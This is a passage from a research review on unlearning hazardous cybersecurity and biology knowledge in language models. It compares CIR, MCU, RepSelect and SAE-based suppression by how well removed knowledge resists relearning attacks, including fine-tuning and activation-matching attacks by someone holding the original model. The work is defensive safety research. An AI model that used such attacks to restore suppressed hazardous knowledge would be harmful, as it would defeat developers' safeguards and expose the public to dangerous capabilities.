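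where a is the activation entering the layer, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. CIR uses PCA to find the directions that are common in each of these vectors and removes them before multiplying.

A small example shows why this could help. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is active on most text of a certain kind, while the second and third are each active for only one fact. Fact V produces the activation v = (10, 1, 0) and fact T produces t = (10, 0, 1). An update computed from V changes the layer's output on any input x in proportion to v · x, which is 101 for V and 100 for T. Almost all of this effect comes from the shared coordinate, so the update damages everything else that uses that coordinate, and fine-tuning on T also repairs the damage to V.

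If the developer first sets the shared coordinate to zero, the effect is 1 on V and 0 on T. The step must then be about 100 times larger to change V as much as before. But fine-tuning on T then does not change the weights applied to V's own coordinate, because T's activation is zero there.

Sondej and Yang report that accuracy on hazardous biology, measured after an attack, dropped 30 times as much with their method as with Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that reroutes harmful activations. For cybersecurity, it dropped 6 times as much. Ratios like these can be large simply because the earlier method barely lowered accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' later results are easier to judge because they include the accuracies themselves.

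Xiao and colleagues' method, *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), applies a similar filter one step earlier, inside the loss. It builds on activation losses, including *MLP Breaking*, which pushes the output of each MLP block to a right angle with its original value. MCU first subtracts from both vectors their projection onto the prominent directions, which are the average direction of the forget set's activations and its top principal components, up to 32 in all. A runtime edit uses the same subtraction to remove the prominent directions from the hidden state, whereas MCU removes them from the loss, so changing them does little to reduce the loss and training has to change the other directions instead.

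Xiao and colleagues ran these methods on Llama 3.1 8B with cybersecurity questions. They had the models relearn one set of facts and tested them on another. They measured accuracy as the average probability of the right option. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | Loss defined on | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
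| Gradient ascent | Outputs | 25.1% | 57.0% | 61.3% |
| NPO | Outputs | 23.9% | 57.1% | 60.6% |
| RMU | Activations | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | Activations | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | Activations | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | Activations | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | Activations | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | Activations | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

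Without a filter, accuracy returns almost to its original level after relearning for both families of methods, and the two differ by less than three points. Adding CIR lowers the relearned accuracy by nearly 19 points and preserves almost all of the model's general knowledge. Adding MCU lowers it by another 5.6 points, and using SAM instead of MCU lowers it even more. However, MCU beat SAM on hazardous biology and on dates of historical events.

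After relearning, RMU, which uses an activation loss, scored 49.8% on biology, against 69.0% for gradient ascent and 66.7% for NPO. The lower score suggests deeper forgetting, but some of the difference may be general damage that relearning did not repair, because RMU had also cut MMLU accuracy to 45.5%, lower than either of the other methods.

### Which directions to spare

Xiao and colleagues checked whether MCU works because of the particular directions it spares or because it spares any directions at all. They repeated the cybersecurity run with three sets of 32 directions, always using MLP Breaking with CIR:

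| Directions left out of the loss | After unlearning | After relearning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most prominent (MCU) | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 points |
| Middle-ranked | 19.6% | 36.9% | 17.4 points |
| Random | 19.9% | 37.6% | 17.7 points |

The gap overstates the contrast because the second and third models started well below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of their rise is only a return to chance. The relearned accuracies differ by five or six points. This difference is still evidence that the choice of subspace matters, because sparing random directions did no better than CIR alone, which ended at 37.2%. In a separate comparison of models with nearly the same accuracy before relearning, adding MCU lowered the relearned score from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

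These differences are not much larger than the effect of changing MCU's settings. On biology, relearned accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 36.7% depending on how many directions Xiao and colleagues spared. It also rose to 35.4%, worse than without MCU, when they stopped treating the average activation as a separate direction.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack in which someone with the original model trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Gradient ascent failed completely, with cybersecurity accuracy returning to 58.6%. The model with CIR reached 35.8%, and the one with both CIR and MCU reached only 28.7%. Because this attack had direct access to the activations that unlearning had changed, the result is good evidence that the resistance does not depend on one relearning loss.

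### RepSelect filters an output loss

CIR and MCU might seem to favour the activation family, but the filter also works with an output loss. *RepSelect*, which Sondej and Yang developed with Adam Mahdi, starts from plain gradient ascent. It adds up the weight gradients over one pass through the forget set, damps their most prominent directions and applies the result as a single update. The damping is gradual:

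a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(vᵢ · a)vᵢ

where λᵢ is the singular value of direction vᵢ and λ_min is the smallest among the 512 directions damped. A direction with ten times the smallest singular value keeps a tenth of its strength. The same damping applies to the output gradients. Before all this, a temporary LoRA adapter trained on the forget set brings the unwanted knowledge to the surface, so that the gradients act on it.

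*RepSelect* covers three models and five datasets, including the ten people from RWKU. Every method was allowed the same amount of damage to the model, measured as KL divergence on Wikipedia text, and was then tested with ten epochs of fine-tuning on related material. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times that of the best rival. The rivals were GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU. RepSelect, which uses an output loss with a filter, therefore outperformed RMU, which uses an activation loss.

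The absolute numbers are more mixed. On hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B, RepSelect lowered the average per-token probability of the right answer from 0.160 to 0.017, and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.033. Before fine-tuning, NPO had lowered it only to 0.136 and RMU to 0.159, because the limit on damage was too tight for them to do much. Their small effect inflates the ratio. On text about abusing animals, RepSelect lowered the probability of harmful replies from 0.156 to 0.128, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.178, above its starting value. The reported improvement there is relative to an unmodified model that presumably received the same fine-tuning.

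The analysis of where the updates go supports Xiao and colleagues' account. Within the directions analysed in one layer of Llama, a fine-tuning attack put 34% of its change into the 50 most prominent. The rival unlearning methods, which don't filter their updates, put 33% to 41% of their change into the same 50, where fine-tuning will overwrite it. RepSelect put about 6% there.

*RepSelect* also describes the low-variance directions as specific to the forget set, but its own figures suggest that the most prominent directions are more specific. Activations on the forget set vary about four times as much as activations on the retain set along the most prominent directions, but only about 1.3 times as much along the least prominent. Editing the prominent directions is risky because activations on the retain set also vary a great deal along them in absolute terms. That is a reason to spare them,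 but it doesn't make the low-variance directions specific to the subject.

A later variant fits this interpretation better. It takes its directions from the retain set and divides by the squared singular values, which damps the directions that the retained text uses most. In the test on famous people with Qwen 3.5 9B, the answer probability after relearning was 23.8% with retain-set directions and 37.5% with forget-set directions.

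### Random directions as a control

Unlike MCU, CIR and RepSelect, which choose directions to spare, subject-subspace methods choose directions to suppress. They need their own control, because suppressing any set of directions strongly enough will lower a model's scores. SSPU, which selects features with a sparse autoencoder, had no such control.

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared selected directions with random ones in LLaDA 8B. This is a diffusion language model, which starts from a partly masked text and fills in the gaps over several rounds, whereas an ordinary model writes one token after another. They ranked SAE features by how much more active the features were on cybersecurity text than on general text, much as SSPU does, and took the top 64 at each of three layers. They then trained a LoRA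 adapter to shrink the hidden states' projection onto those features' directions. The controls used either 64 random directions or 64 random features from the same SAE.

| Directions suppressed | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03% | 64.61% | 0% |
| Random | 32.36% | 62.19% | 90% |
| Random SAE features | 30.23% | 61.69% | – |
| Selected SAE features | 26.82% | 60.34% | 91% |

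The selected directions lowered the target score most, but they also did the most damage elsewhere. At a setting where the model scored 62.7% on MMLU with either selected or random directions, it scored 34.2% on cybersecurity with the selected ones and 35.4% with the random ones, a difference within the margin of error. With much weaker suppression, the scores averaged over three training runs were 41.2% and 41.1%. In one exploratory run with a newly trained SAE, the selected features lowered the cybersecurity score by 2.4 points more than random ones at equal MMLU accuracy, but the model also gave fewer valid answers.

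The empty answers are a bigger problem for the headline figures. Under strong suppression, the model wrote nothing for about 90 of 100 cybersecurity questions. It still received a multiple-choice score, because scoring depends only on which of the four answer letters is most probable. Those four letters together typically had 0.22% of the probability, down from 98% in the original model. The model's written answer was blank on 24 of the 27 questions scored as correct.

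Seo and Kim also identify a flaw in this way of choosing directions. An SAE feature is active only when the hidden state points one way along its direction, but the training loss shrinks the projection whether it is positive or negative. Suppose that cybersecurity text has a projection of +2 along a direction and general text has a projection of −3. The feature is active only on the cybersecurity text, so it seems specific to that subject. But the squared projections are 4 and 9, so suppressing the direction affects the general text more. Seo and Kim found this pattern in LLaDA's hidden states during the early and middle rounds of generation.

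Seo and Kim varied the directions to suppress and measured immediate forgetting, whereas Xiao and colleagues' control varied the directions to spare and measured what came back, so the two results do not contradict each other. There is now reasonable evidence that the choice of directions to spare matters. The evidence that a subject's own directions are better targets than random ones is weak, and it comes from a broad topic in an unusual kind of model.

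### The most visible direction may be the easiest to restore

These findings raise a problem for methods that start from a mean difference, the most visible trace of a subject. *RepSelect* finds that the high-variance principal components of the activations align with the mean difference 20 to 67 times as closely as the low-variance ones. If Xiao and colleagues' law holds, relearning first reverses changes along high-variance directions. A model trained to suppress the mean difference would then be suppressing what an attacker can most easily bring back. Neither paper tests this inference, which combines their separate results.

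There is a more direct reason to expect this when the subject is a person. The mean difference for Stephen King is what all prompts about him have in common, including the prompts an attacker would fine-tune on. Training on his birthplace could restore the model's recognition of his name, and the later layers could then supply the titles of his novels.

The inference could also fail because the alignment figure comes from comparing a forget set with general text from the same field, and the difference between King and other novelists may lie along quieter directions. The inference applies only to changes that a developer trains into the weights. If the developer instead applies the projection at runtime, fine-tuning leaves it in place, though the model might learn to carry the facts along other directions.

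One possible compromise is to divide the mean difference by the variance of retained text, as RepSelect's later variant does with gradients. Suppose the difference is (4, 1) and retained text has variance 16 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. Dividing gives (0.25, 4), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. The difference along that coordinate is only 1, but this is two standard deviations of retained text, compared with one along the first. The new direction therefore separates the subject better, and removing it disturbs other text less.

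A test of the inference would use one model, one set of people and one activation loss, and vary only the direction suppressed: the mean difference, the rescaled difference, a low-variance direction or a random one. Including NPO, with and without a filter on its updates, would allow a comparison with the output family. Each version should train until it reaches the same level of forgetting with the same damage to other knowledge, over several random seeds. The test would then fine-tune each model on some facts about a person and check whether it can answer questions about other facts that do not follow from them, in both written and multiple-choice form.

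A second round of fine-tuning, on facts about other people, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the mean difference is fragile because it encodes the model's recognition of one person, the forgotten facts should return after training on that person's other facts but stay hidden after training on anyone else's. If they return equally, the weakness comes from the high-variance directions that many subjects share. If the random direction withstands fine-tuning as well as the others, the choice of what to suppress matters little, and developers would do better to work on which directions to leave intact.
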